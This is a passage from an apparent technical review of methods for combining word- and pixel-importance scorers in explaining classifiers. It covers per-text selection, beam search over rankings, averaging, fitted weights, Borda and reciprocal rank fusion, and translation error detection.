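Chrysostomou and Aletras also removed scorers from the pool one at a time. Comprehensiveness fell as the pool shrank, and in most datasets sufficiency fell too. Even a scorer that did badly alone could help, as attention weights did on SST, because it needs to produce the best rationale for only some texts.

The largest reported loss came from removing scaled attention on Evidence Inference, which lowered comprehensiveness from 0.84 to 0.70. The best single scorer on that dataset reached 0.80, so the reduced pool did worse than one scorer alone. That scorer was almost certainly scaled attention, because if one of the remaining scorers had reached 0.80, selecting among them would have given about 0.80 or higher.

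This matters for the four scorers compared here, because two of them added little on these classifiers. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Variable Instance-Level Explainability for Text Classification*, an earlier version of the work, used a pool of four: attention, scaled attention, gradient-times-input and integrated gradients. This version measured F1 against the true labels and averaged it over the four datasets and both types of rationale:

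| Rationale masked | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Random words | 76.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.4 |
| Gradient-times-input | 72.8 |
| Attention | 62.0 |
| Scaled attention | 61.6 |
| Selection from the four scorers | 55.5 |

Masking the words chosen by integrated gradients or gradient-times-input hurt the classifier only slightly more than masking random words. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) reports a similar gap between the scorers, after training BERT on six sets of reviews and testing each classifier on reviews from the same source and from two others. Scaled attention had the highest comprehensiveness and sufficiency in all 18 combinations. For a classifier trained on reviews of musical instruments and tested on reviews of groceries, comprehensiveness was 0.51 for scaled attention, 0.29 for integrated gradients, and 0.27 for both gradient-times-input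 and random scores. The study recommends using a scorer on texts from a new source only if it beats random scores there.

These results weaken the case for choosing a scorer for each text, but they do not refute it. A scorer can have the best average on every dataset and still be the wrong choice for many individual texts. The study also left out LIME, which had beaten scaled attention on MultiRC.

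The 2021 version also directly compares selection with averaging. Hoping to save computation, Chrysostomou and Aletras rescaled each scorer's output to add up to 1, averaged the four, and built the rationale from the combined ranking. The average F1 after masking, where lower is better, was 63.2 with this method and 54.4 when they selected both the scorer and the rationale length for each text. This comparison unfairly favors selection, which already uses the classifier's response to masking. Scaled attention alone has no such advantage, and it still did better than averaging, with an F1 of 61.6. Two of the four averaged scorers barely beat random words, so equal weights may have diluted the better two.

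### Choosing the length and type of rationale

The same deletion test can set the length of the rationale. Chrysostomou and Aletras mask the top-scored token, then the top two, and so on up to the usual fixed length, and keep the length at which the output changes most. Increasing the length in steps of 2% of the text, instead of one token at a time, cut the time per MultiRC text from 3.07 to 0.51 seconds with little loss of comprehensiveness. They can also use the test to choose between scattered words and a contiguous span.

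Each cell gives comprehensiveness and then sufficiency:

| Chosen for each text | SST | MultiRC | AG News | Evidence Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (best fixed scorer, top-k) | 0.54 / 0.68 | 0.42 / 0.12 | 0.28 / 0.37 | 0.80 / 0.43 |
| Length | 0.52 / 0.61 | 0.46 / 0.11 | 0.27 / 0.30 | 0.82 / 0.37 |
| Scorer and length | 0.55 / 0.59 | 0.62 / 0.07 | 0.39 / 0.38 | 0.86 / 0.36 |
| Scorer, length and type | 0.57 / 0.60 | 0.69 / 0.06 | 0.41 / 0.39 | 0.88 / 0.49 |

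Top-k rationales shrank on average from 20% of the text to 16% on SST and AG News, from 20% to 15% on MultiRC, and from 10% to about 7% on Evidence Inference. On the two datasets with long texts, the shorter rationales were also more comprehensive. Chrysostomou and Aletras take this to mean that a fixed length sometimes includes words that do not support the prediction.

On SST and AG News, choosing the length slightly lowered comprehensiveness. That is odd, because a search that includes the full fixed length should do at least as well as using that length every time. Using the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of the fall in probability could explain part of the difference. Rounding may also contribute, since a single token matters a great deal in an 18-word sentence.

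The best type of rationale depends on the test. On Evidence Inference, the best fixed scorer with contiguous spans had a sufficiency of 0.85 and a comprehensiveness of 0.55. When the deletion test chose everything, sufficiency was 0.49 and comprehensiveness was 0.88. Always showing a span is therefore much better here for readers who want a rationale that supports the prediction by itself.

One example from this dataset concerns a trial of two bone-graft materials. The classifier wrongly predicted that a bone-healing score had increased significantly at 12 months. The fixed-length rationale was a long passage that contained the correct answer, "no difference between the two sides at 12 months". The shorter rationale stopped earlier, after the words about significantly better scores at 3 months. Both had perfect scores of 1.0 for sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Chrysostomou and Aletras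 prefer the shorter one because it relates directly to the mistaken prediction. It may well be the better explanation, but their reason is that it makes sense to a reader, which is an argument from plausibility.

### The same test selects and grades

The selection rule selects the rationale whose masking changes the output most. Comprehensiveness then measures how much the probability of the predicted class drops when that rationale is masked. If the rule used this drop as its measure of change, selection and evaluation would be the same test.

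If the rule used the fall in the predicted class's probability, one of the four measures that Chrysostomou and Aletras tried, it would select the rationale with the highest normalised comprehensiveness for each text. Normalised comprehensiveness is that fall, with negative values set to zero, divided by the fall that an empty input causes, and the divisor is the same for every rationale of a given text. The selected rationales would therefore score at least as high as those from any fixed scorer, both on every text and on average over a dataset. The Jensen–Shannon divergence does not strictly guarantee this, but Chrysostomou and Aletras report that the two measures performed comparably.

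The rise in comprehensiveness on all four datasets is not evidence that selection finds more faithful rationales, and neither is the fall in F1, which also comes from masking the rationale. The lower comprehensiveness of smaller pools is not evidence either, because removing a candidate can never raise the maximum comprehensiveness.

The size of the gain is not guaranteed, but it is hard to interpret because luck can contribute to it. Suppose six scorers picked words at random, and masking each one's rationale lowered the probability by an amount equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.4. Each scorer would average 0.20. The largest of six independent falls would average 0.4 × 6/7 = 0.34, so selection would gain 0.14 by luck alone. The actual gains on MultiRC and AG News were 0.17 and 0.13. Real scorers choose overlapping words, so luck would help less than in this example. Testing a pool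 of six random rationales would measure how much less, but Chrysostomou and Aletras do not report that test.

The 2021 version has a control meant to choose a scorer at random for each text, but it probably masked random words instead. Its average F1 after masking was 79.2, far worse than the 54.4 for selection. Random words also averaged 79.2, and the two sets of results are nearly identical on every dataset. A random mixture of scorers should average between the best and the worst in the pool, but the worst averaged 73.4 under the same conditions.

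Chrysostomou and Aletras explicitly assume that removing important words causes a large change in the output, so the most faithful of several rationales is the one whose removal causes the largest change. They cite earlier studies that make the same assumption. Under this assumption, selection is correct by definition, and the comprehensiveness results only confirm that it works as intended. Masking 10% to 20% of the text is also close to the masking used in BERT's pre-training.

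The premise can still fail when the classifier reacts to the masks themselves. If one scorer selects the real evidence and another selects words whose absence merely confuses the classifier, the rule will pick whichever words have the larger effect. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) greatly improved a model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without altering its predictions or explanations on ordinary test texts. Their method works because a rationale alone, or a text without its rationale, is unlike the texts the model normally receives. A selection rule based on masked texts would be open to the same manipulation.

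Sufficiency is a partial check on selection, because the selection rule never uses it. If selection only found words whose absence confuses the classifier, those words would probably be poor evidence by themselves. Selection beat the individual scorers on sufficiency in 18 of 24 comparisons, which suggests that it often finds real evidence. Its losses to the best fixed scorer on three datasets do not show the opposite, because a method that optimises removal should be expected to do somewhat worse on sufficiency. In the toy review, for example, the best words to remove were different from the best words to keep.

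But sufficiency is a weak check. It is measured with 80% or 90% of the text hidden, and in Zhao and Aletras's experiments on the same four datasets, real scorers often did no better on it than random scores. On MultiRC, all the values are also close to zero. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) makes the general point that when criteria rank the same explanations differently, which explanation counts as more faithful depends partly on the criterion chosen.

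### Searching for the best ranking directly

In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) call a test of explanations solvable if a scorer can compute its own grade and search for the explanation that maximises it. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are solvable because they need only the text, the classifier and the explanation, all of which the scorer has. By contrast, researchers test a classifier's predictions against correct labels that the classifier doesn't have. Occlusion already solves one simple test, which checks whether removing the top-ranked word changes the predicted class.

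They see this more as an opportunity than as a flaw. They suggest searching directly for the best explanation if comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure an explanation's quality. This is a problem for per-text selection. If the deletion test measures faithfulness well, a search can find sets of words that none of the six scorers proposes, and if it doesn't, passing the test proves little.

Their method is beam search, which builds a ranking one word at a time:

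1. Try every word of the text as the most important one.
2. Keep the 100 best partial rankings, judged by comprehensiveness minus sufficiency (in the original version, where lower sufficiency is better).
3. Extend each of them with every remaining word, and again keep the best 100.
4. Continue until every word has a rank.

On sentences from SST, which average 19 words, the search took 4.37 seconds and LIME took 4.75. Keeping only the best partial ranking at each step cut the search to 0.38 seconds, and it still beat LIME on both tests. Search time rises steeply with text length. Even the fastest version tries about 47,000 partial rankings to order all the words of a 305-word MultiRC text, while selecting from six scorers takes only six extra runs at any length. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) also optimises explanations directly, for curves that track a model's output as features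 are inserted or deleted.

Searching for explanations that score well could produce ones that are good only at scoring well, and Zhou and Shah looked for signs of this. They graded the rankings with four tests that the search had not used. The search did best on one, the share of words that must be removed before the predicted class changes, but worse than both LIME and occlusion on two others. They consider the fourth test flawed because random rankings scored best on it. They also added random noise to the rankings, because a ranking that relied on unusual reactions to particular word combinations should lose its advantage quickly. The search's scores fell slightly faster than the others on some tests, but it kept its lead on the tests it was built for.

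### A test with planted evidence

The third check is the most informative, because it uses information unavailable to any scorer. Zhou and Shah gave the SST sentences random labels, so that the original words no longer predicted the label, and then planted evidence for the new labels. In one version they added a word such as "terrible" or "excellent" at the beginning or end, and in another a whole sentence such as "I like this movie." In a third they changed common words to match the label, so that "a", "an" and "the" all became "a" for one label and "the" for the other. A classifier trained on these texts can do well only by using the planted words, so a good scorer should rank them highest.

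They made each version twice, once with planted evidence for both labels and once with planted evidence for only one. Precision is the share of the k planted words that rank in the top k. The last column shows precision averaged over the six resulting datasets, and the other columns come from the ordinary SST classifier.

| Scorer | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Words removed to change the prediction | Precision on planted words |
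|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 72.3% | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 39.6% | 0.62 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 40.6% | 0.72 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 28.1% | 0.79 |
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 25.2% | 0.79 |

Beam search beats LIME on the first three measures, which all depend on removing or keeping words, but the two are level on the planted words. Optimising for the deletion tests therefore neither helped nor hurt beam search in finding the evidence.

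The results for added sentences suggest that deletion tests work best when the classifier relies on whether some words are present, and less well when it relies on which of two alternatives appears. When only one label had an added sentence, beam search reached a precision of 0.92 and LIME 0.84. Deleting that sentence produces a text typical of the other label, which is what a deletion test requires. When both labels had an added sentence, precision fell to 0.67 for beam search and 0.72 for LIME. Deletion then leaves a text typical of neither label, because the other label would have had a different sentence in the same place.

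Per-text selection should have the same weakness, since it also evaluates words by removing them. But Zhou and Shah tested a search over all rankings, on short sentences and with one type of classifier, so their results do not show how well choosing among six scorers would work. Nobody appears to have repeated Chrysostomou and Aletras's per-text selection with planted words, or with the stitched texts that Mariotti and colleagues used to test single scorers.

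## Averaging, weighting and voting: what image experiments show

Most experiments on pooling scorers explain image classifiers, not text classifiers. The scorers give every pixel a number, and the rationale is a set of pixels or square patches. The same pooling formulas work on text, because token scores and pixel scores are both lists of numbers, but the results are less certain to carry over. A typical test image has about 50,000 pixels, most of them similar to their neighbours, while a sentence may have 20 tokens and stop making sense when one is missing. Researchers can blur part of an image, but a word has no obvious blurred version. Several of the pools also include Grad-CAM, which was designed for image networks, and only one pool in this section includes all four of gradient-times-input, integrated gradients, LIME and occlusion.

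### The plain mean and the variance-adjusted mean

Laura Rieger and Lars Kai Hansen introduced two simple pools in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*. For the plain mean, they rescale each scorer's output so that its scores add up to 1, then average the scores of each feature (a pixel here, a token in a text):

mean score of feature i = (1/J) Σ_j s_ij

Here s_ij is the score that scorer j gives to feature i, and J is the number of scorers. The variance-adjusted mean divides this by the disagreement about the feature:

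adjusted score of feature i = (mean score of feature i) / (σ_i + ε)

The standard deviation σ_i of the J scores is large when the scores differ widely, which lowers the feature's importance. The constant ε prevents division by almost zero when the scores are nearly equal.

The smaller ε is, the more disagreement between scorers lowers a token's score. Suppose two scorers both give "acting" 0.40, but one gives "superb" 0.55 and the other gives it 0.35. "Superb" has the higher mean, 0.45, but a σ of 0.10. If ε is 0.1, "acting" scores higher, 4.00 to 2.25. If ε is 1, "superb" scores higher, 0.41 to 0.40, as it does under the plain mean.

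Rieger and Hansen tried constants of 1, 10 and 100 times the average σ in the dataset and settled on 10. At that setting, tripling a feature's disagreement from the average lowers its score by only 15%. The two pools should therefore behave almost identically, as they did in practice.

To test them, the researchers divided ImageNet photographs into about 300 segments and replaced the segments with neutral filling, starting with the most important. They measured how quickly the classifier's output fell, which resembles comprehensiveness averaged over many rationale lengths. The pool contained five gradient-based methods, including integrated gradients. LIME took part in the comparison but was not in the pool. Higher scores are better:

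| Network | LIME | Best method in the pool | Plain mean | Variance-adjusted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 74.0 | 78.7 | 79.9 | 80.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 67.6 | 77.8 | 81.1 | 81.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 66.7 | 80.9 | 80.9 | 81.0 |
| VGG19 | 73.4 | 86.1 | 86.6 | 86.7 |
| Xception | 74.0 | 75.0 | 76.7 | 76.7 |

The plain mean beat every individual method on four networks and tied with the best one on ResNet-50. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, the pools only matched the best individual methods.

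### Putting scorers on one scale

Making each scorer's output add up to 1 is one way to rescale it. *NormEnsembleXAI* (Hryniewska-Guzik, Sawicki and Biecek, 2024) compared several ways, using a pool of twelve methods that includes all four scorers. One of its tests removes pixels in order of importance and tracks the output of a ResNet-18 network, so lower is better. The twelve methods averaged 0.051 on their own. Subtracting each method's mean score and dividing by its standard deviation before averaging the methods' scores gave 0.023. Using the median and the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the scores) instead gave 0.061, worse than the methods' individual average.

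The division probably explains the difference. A method that gives most pixels a score near zero has a tiny interquartile range, so dividing by it inflates the few large scores until they dominate the pool. Subtracting a constant from all of one scorer's outputs matters less for a rationale, because it lowers every token's pooled score by the same amount and leaves the order unchanged. But it can make weak evidence for a class look like evidence against it, which changes the rationale if one sorts tokens by absolute value.

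Mahlau and Nolde (2022), in *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques*, also favour dividing by the standard deviation. It did nearly as well as the best of their four rescalings on both of their tests.

### What averaging guarantees

Rieger and Hansen proved that the mean has a lower error than a typical member, but they defined error relative to a hypothetical true explanation, which nobody can observe. Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, proved a more general result that also covers measurable targets.

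Take infidelity, the squared-error test that Shilpika and colleagues used on language models. For one alteration of the input, let t be the actual fall in the output and p_j the fall that scorer j predicts by adding up its scores for the altered features. The pool gives each scorer a weight w_j, and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Since each prediction is a sum of scores, the pool's prediction is the weighted average of its members' predictions, p̄ = Σ_j w_j p_j. The weighted mean of the members' errors is then

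Σ_j w_j (p_j − t)² = Σ_j w_j (p_j − p̄ + p̄ − t)²

= Σ_j w_j (p_j − p̄)² + 2(p̄ − t) Σ_j w_j (p_j − p̄) + (p̄ − t)²

The middle term is zero, because the weighted deviations from a weighted average always cancel. Rearranging the rest gives

(p̄ − t)² = Σ_j w_j (p_j − t)² − Σ_j w_j (p_j − p̄)²

The pool's error equals the weighted mean of its members' errors minus their spread. Averaging both sides over many alterations gives Decker and colleagues' theorem. It holds for any test that applies a linear operation to the scores, such as summing some of them, and measures the squared distance from the result to a target.

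Suppose deleting a word really lowers the output by 1.0, and two scorers with equal weights estimate that effect:

| Two scores | Their errors | Mean error | Spread | Pooled score | Pool's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.2 | 0.16 and 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.64 and 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 and 1.2 | 0.64 and 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.09 |

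The spread is never negative, so the pool always matches or beats the average member. It beats the better member only in the top row. When both scores are too low, as in the middle row, their average is also too low and is further from the truth than the better score. When the scores fall on opposite sides of the truth, the pool beats the better one only if the larger miss is less than three times the smaller. In the bottom row the misses are 0.8 and 0.2, so the pool is further from the truth than the better score.

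A similar condition applies over many alterations. Let A be the average squared error of the worse scorer, B that of the better one, and C the average product of their misses. The equal-weight pool has an error of (A + B + 2C)/4, which is below B only if A + 2C < 3B. If the misses are unrelated, C is zero, and the pool beats the better scorer as long as the worse one has less than three times its error. If both tend to miss in the same direction, C is positive, and the worse scorer's error must be lower still for the pool to beat the better one.

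Decker and colleagues measured infidelity for seven methods on DenseNet121, an image network. The seven methods had an average infidelity of 2.834, while the plain mean of their attribution scores had an infidelity of 2.661. The best single method, SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, had an infidelity of 2.604. The plain mean also did worse than the best single method on the other four networks, though on two of them the difference was less than 1%.

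### Why the guarantee does not cover top-k rationales

A top-k rationale depends only on which scores are largest, and picking the largest scores is not a linear operation. A pool can therefore have a much lower squared error than its members and still choose a worse rationale. Take a classifier that adds a fixed amount for each of three words, and two invented scorers, A and B:

| Word | True effect | A | B | Mean |
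|---|---|---|---|---|
| acting | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| superb | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| but | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Total squared error | | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.095 |

Averaging removes over 80% of the error, but it selects a worse word than either scorer when the rationale is a single word. A selects "acting" and B selects "superb", and deleting either lowers the output by 0.50. The mean selects "but", whose deletion lowers it by only 0.20. Averaging nearly cancels the scorers' large errors on "acting" and "superb", while their shared overestimate of "but" remains.

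Tests that use only the order of the scores give mixed results for averaging. Mahlau and Nolde pooled seven methods on 2,000 ImageNet images. Their insertion test adds pixels to a noise image, most important first, and a good explanation makes the class probability rise quickly. Their deletion test replaces pixels with noise in the same order, and the probability should fall quickly. The plain mean beat all seven methods on insertion, but integrated gradients and two others beat it on deletion, which is more similar to comprehensiveness than insertion is.

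Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues used five kinds of test, and on each of them at least one single method beat the pools. The winning method varied from test to test, so they recommend pooling because it performs reasonably on all of them. Chatterjee and colleagues similarly aim only to avoid the worst result on any measure with their rank-based pools of tabular explanations. That is useful to someone who doesn't know which scorer to trust, but it doesn't mean a pool is more faithful than the best scorer.

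### Weights fitted to each image

Equal weights give a poor scorer as much influence as a good one. In the example with scores of 0.6 and 1.2, weights of 1/3 and 2/3 would give 1.0. With scores of 0.2 and 0.6, it is best to put all the weight on 0.6, since no average of the two is closer to 1.0.

Decker and colleagues find such weights separately for each image. They make 50 random alterations, each replacing a fifth of the image with a blurred version, and record by how much every method's prediction misses the actual change. They then minimise

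Σ_i Σ_j w_i w_j M_ij

where M_ij is the average product of the misses of methods i and j. The weights must be non-negative and add up to 1. Minimising a quadratic expression under linear constraints like these is called a quadratic program, and standard software quickly finds the best solution.

On the 50 alterations used for fitting, the weighted pool cannot do worse than its best member, because giving that member all the weight is one of the options. It could still do worse on new alterations. Decker and colleagues prove a bound on this loss that shrinks with the square root of the number of alterations, but the bound is very loose. With seven methods, 50 alterations and 95% confidence, it is almost four times the largest squared error that any member can make, so it rules nothing out. The real evidence is their test on 200 fresh alterations of each image. Lower infidelity is better:

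| Network | Best single method | Plain mean | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.604 | 2.661 | 2.390 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.916 | 2.928 | 2.595 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.478 | 0.479 | 0.443 |
| DeiT | 0.385 | 0.449 | 0.335 |
| SwinT | 0.367 | 0.377 | 0.335 |

The fitted weights scored best on all five networks, with a margin of 8% on DenseNet121. They also scored best on ResNet-18 when the test replaced pixels with zeros or the image's average colour instead of blurring them. Testing on new alterations rules out a chance fit to the original 50, but the procedure still optimises the same measure used to evaluate it, as per-text selection does.

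It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from averaging. The table compares weights that change from image to image with the best single method, which is the same for every image. Many methods have weights ranging from 0 to 1, and the solver sometimes drops a bad explanation. Picking the best single method for each image, using the same 50 alterations, might achieve part of the gain, but Decker and colleagues do not report that comparison.

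The gain did not reliably carry over to a test of the top-ranked pixels. On ResNet-18, with a partly different pool, they removed the most important pixels and measured the change in the classifier's confidence, where a more negative number is better:

| Explanation | Top 10% removed | Top 20% | Top 30% | Average, 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single method | −3.09 | −4.86 | −6.79 | −9.84 |
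| Plain mean | −2.21 | −3.98 | −5.68 | −9.57 |
| Weights fitted to infidelity | −2.66 | −4.50 | −6.12 | −9.50 |
| Weights fitted to stability | −3.36 | −5.48 | −7.17 | −10.37 |

Weights fitted to infidelity beat the plain mean when the test removed few pixels, but never beat the best single method in these columns. The weights that did best were fitted to keep the explanation stable when the image changes slightly. Their success may be partly a coincidence, because the two most stable single methods on this network, guided backpropagation and VarGrad, were also the two best on the removal test. Weights that favoured stability would therefore have favoured them.

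Decker and colleagues also tested which pools benefit most. Infidelity on ResNet-18 was 2.82 with three gradient methods, 2.92 with three perturbation methods (LIME, Shapley values and feature ablation, a relative of occlusion), and 2.76 with all six. This fits the identity, since methods that work differently are less likely to err in the same direction. Adding more methods soon made little difference. In a separate comparison, infidelity fell from 2.69 with two methods to 2.46 with three, then only to 2.43 with seven.

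Fitting weights in this way would add about 50 forward runs per text, whereas LIME needs 5,000. However, Decker and colleagues take the absolute value of every score and divide by the largest, and that step would need changing. In the film review from the first section, it would turn the −0.30 for "drags" into +0.50, so a word that counts against "positive" would be pooled as evidence for it. Fitting weights to stability would take far more compute, because every scorer has to explain every altered text. For 200 tokens and the four scorers, 50 alterations would take about 265,000 forward runs.

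*A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (2026) uses a weighted average of six methods on a language model. It evaluates the methods on stability and on sparseness (how far importance is concentrated on a few features). Neither measures faithfulness, since a scorer could do well on both by picking the same few irrelevant words every time.

Another option is to learn the combination from human annotations. Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues tested a regression model that takes the scores of all the methods and predicts the outlines people drew around the object in each image. The combination was more plausible than the average single method, with its highest-scored pixel falling inside the object 81% of the time, compared with 72%. But it was less faithful, scoring 0.102 on the pixel-removal test, where lower is better, compared with 0.051 for the average method.

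### Borda count and reciprocal rank fusion

Voting avoids the problem of scale by using only ranks. It makes most sense when the scorers' ranks mean more than the sizes of their scores, which is not always true. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit-risk predictions, LIME and SHAP shared eight of their top ten features but often ranked them differently. LIME's first feature was SHAP's eleventh. The study therefore describes taking the union or intersection of the two feature sets as more defensible than averaging the scores.

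With four words, the Borda count gives three points for first place and none for last. Reciprocal rank fusion instead adds up

1 / (c + rank)

over the scorers, where c is a constant. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, devised it to combine the results of search engines, and set c to 60 after a pilot experiment. Here are invented ranks from four scorers, A to D:

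| Word | A | B | C | D | Borda points | Fusion, c = 60 | Fusion, c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0.0640 | 2.50 |
| acting | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0.0645 | 2.00 |
| plot | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.0638 | 1.92 |
| but | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0.0638 | 1.92 |

"Acting" wins the Borda count although no scorer ranks it first. If the classifier relied mainly on "superb", two scorers would have found the right word, but the Borda count would have ranked "acting" above it. Reciprocal rank fusion with c = 60 also selects "acting". With c = 0, a first place is worth twice as much as a second place, and "superb" wins.

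Cormack and colleagues included the constant to limit the effect of one unusual system that ranks a document very highly. In their pilot, values from 10 to 100 gave similar results. When a search engine ranks a thousand documents with the usual constant, the first is worth 17 times as much as the last. In an 18-word sentence, the top-ranked word is worth only 1.28 times as much as the lowest-ranked. The values in between fall almost linearly, so with that constant, reciprocal rank fusion on a short text is close to a Borda count.

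### Voting with and without a filter

Xu, Anguita and colleagues compared these rules on photographs and medical images in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations* (April 2026). They pooled ten methods, including gradient-times-input, integrated gradients and occlusion but not LIME. They divided each image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and kept the 20 most important. Of the image experiments, this one is the closest to a top-k rationale because it keeps a fixed number of whole patches.

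Their fidelity measure is the classifier's performance after masking the 20 patches. Their consistency measure, judging by the direction in which they report it, is the share of predictions that stay the same. Lower is better for both. "Filtered" pools leave out some of the explanations, by a procedure described below. The results are for ResNet-18, on ImageNet and on DermaMNIST, a set of images of skin lesions:

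| Explanation | ImageNet, fidelity | ImageNet, consistency | DermaMNIST, fidelity | DermaMNIST, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single explanation | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Plain average | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Borda, all ten | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Borda, filtered | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Reciprocal rank fusion, all ten | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Reciprocal rank fusion, filtered | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

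Averaging or voting over all ten methods gave little or no improvement over the best single explanation. Filtering improved both voting rules. On ImageNet, filtered Borda beat the best single explanation on fidelity, 0.31 to 0.34, but lost to it on consistency, 0.37 to 0.34. On the skin images, filtered Borda did better on both measures.

Xu and colleagues also tested the image version of sufficiency by masking everything except the 20 patches. On ImageNet, the classifier's performance was 0.62 for the best single explanation and for both voting rules, with or without the filter. Filtering therefore improved results only when the patches were removed.

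#### The noise model behind the filter

The filter comes from a theory of voting in which every ranking is a noisy copy of one true ranking. The probability that a scorer produces the ranking π when the true ranking is π* is proportional to

exp(−γ · d(π, π*))

Here d is the distance between the two rankings, for example the sum of the differences in rank, and a larger γ means less noise. With four words and γ = 0.5, a ranking that swaps two neighbouring words is at distance 2 and is 37% as likely as the true one. A complete reversal is at distance 8 and is 2% as likely. If the rankings are also independent, the scorers' errors tend to cancel, and a suitable vote has a good chance of recovering the true order.

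Nobody knows the true ranking, so Xu and colleagues use the pooled ranking in its place:

1. Take the top n explanations and combine them by a vote.
2. For every image, measure the distance between each explanation and the combined ranking.
3. Use a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the shapes of two distributions, to check whether the distances follow the exponential pattern.
4. Use the smallest n that passes.

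They attribute the improvement to the match with the noise model, but the experiment does not separate this from the benefit of leaving out weak explanations. They do not say how they choose the top explanations. If they rank them by fidelity, the filter already uses information from the test used to score the pool. They also do not report a plain average of the same n explanations. Mahlau and Nolde found that leaving out weak members can help without any noise model. Their plain mean did worse on insertion after they added the fourth-, fifth- and seventh-best methods, and on deletion the best pool had only two members.

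The check in step 3 also doesn't show whether a pool is close to the truth, because it measures distance from the pool itself. Scorers that all overrate full stops can still pass. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot verify the noise model directly, and that explanations of the same classifier are never independent. To test whether independence matters, they trained separate classifiers on separate parts of the data and pooled the explanations of those classifiers. The results were no different from those for classifiers trained on the same data. But this experiment varies only how much the classifiers have in common, so it does not rule out errors that two scorers share because they work in similar ways.

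The noise model also assumes a single true ranking, but the four scorers did not agree on one for the toy review. A filter that kept only gradient-times-input and occlusion would leave two rankings that agree closely, as would a filter that kept only integrated gradients and unweighted LIME. But the two filtered pools would disagree about whether "superb" matters more than "worth".

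## Finding translation errors with single and averaged word scores

In 2021, several teams pooled word scores for a machine translation competition. They had to explain a model that takes a sentence and its translation and predicts a number for the translation's quality, rather than a class. The scorer must find the words that lower this number, which should be the mistranslated ones. Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras (2021) had proposed this in *Translation Error Detection as Rationale Extraction* as a way to find errors without word-level training labels, which take bilingual experts a lot of time to produce.

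### The Eval4NLP shared task

For the competition described in *The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation* (Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2021), up to four annotators rated each translation and highlighted the words that explained any rating short of perfect. A word counted as wrong if a majority highlighted it. For example, a Romanian sentence about Serbian troops pursuing the retreating Austrians was translated as "Serbian troops started pursuing Austria on 20 August in withdrawal". A majority highlighted "Austria", "in" and "withdrawal".

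Suppose a scorer ranks "Austria" first, then "withdrawal", "August" and "in". The competition used three measures:

- Recall at top-K checks as many top-ranked words as there are errors. The top three include two of the three errors, so recall is 0.67.
- Average precision (AP) goes down the ranking and, at each error, takes the share of words so far that are errors. The shares are 1, 1 and 3/4, which average 0.92.
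- AUC is the share of pairs of one wrong and one correct word in which the wrong word ranks higher. Here it is 20 out of 21, or 0.95. Random scores give about 0.5.

All three measure agreement with people, and therefore plausibility, not faithfulness.

The AUC results for the translated words were:

| | Estonian–English | Romanian–English | Russian–German | German–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with marked errors | 718 | 665 | 1,061 | 911 |
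| Random scores | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| LIME (organisers' baseline) | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| HeyTUDa | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| CLIP-UMD | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| IST-Unbabel | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| NICT-Kyoto | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.85 |

The last two language pairs had no training data even for whole sentences, and LIME did worse than chance on both. NICT-Kyoto won by training on artificial word-level labels, so we can learn little from its result about scorers applied to an existing model. The three teams listed above NICT-Kyoto in the table each pooled scores in a different way.

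### Six scorers and their pools

The HeyTUDa team, Eksi, Gelbing and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Errors in Machine Translation with Absolute Gradient Ensembles*, compared LIME, SHAP and occlusion with DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and layer gradient-times-activation. They applied the last of these to the embeddings, which makes it essentially gradient-times-input, so the comparison covers all four scorers. They also ran LIME and SHAP on a second rating model, XMoverScore, and included those scores in some pools. AUC on the development data was:

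| Scorer or pool | Romanian–English | Estonian–English |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.527 | 0.539 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.544 | 0.545 |
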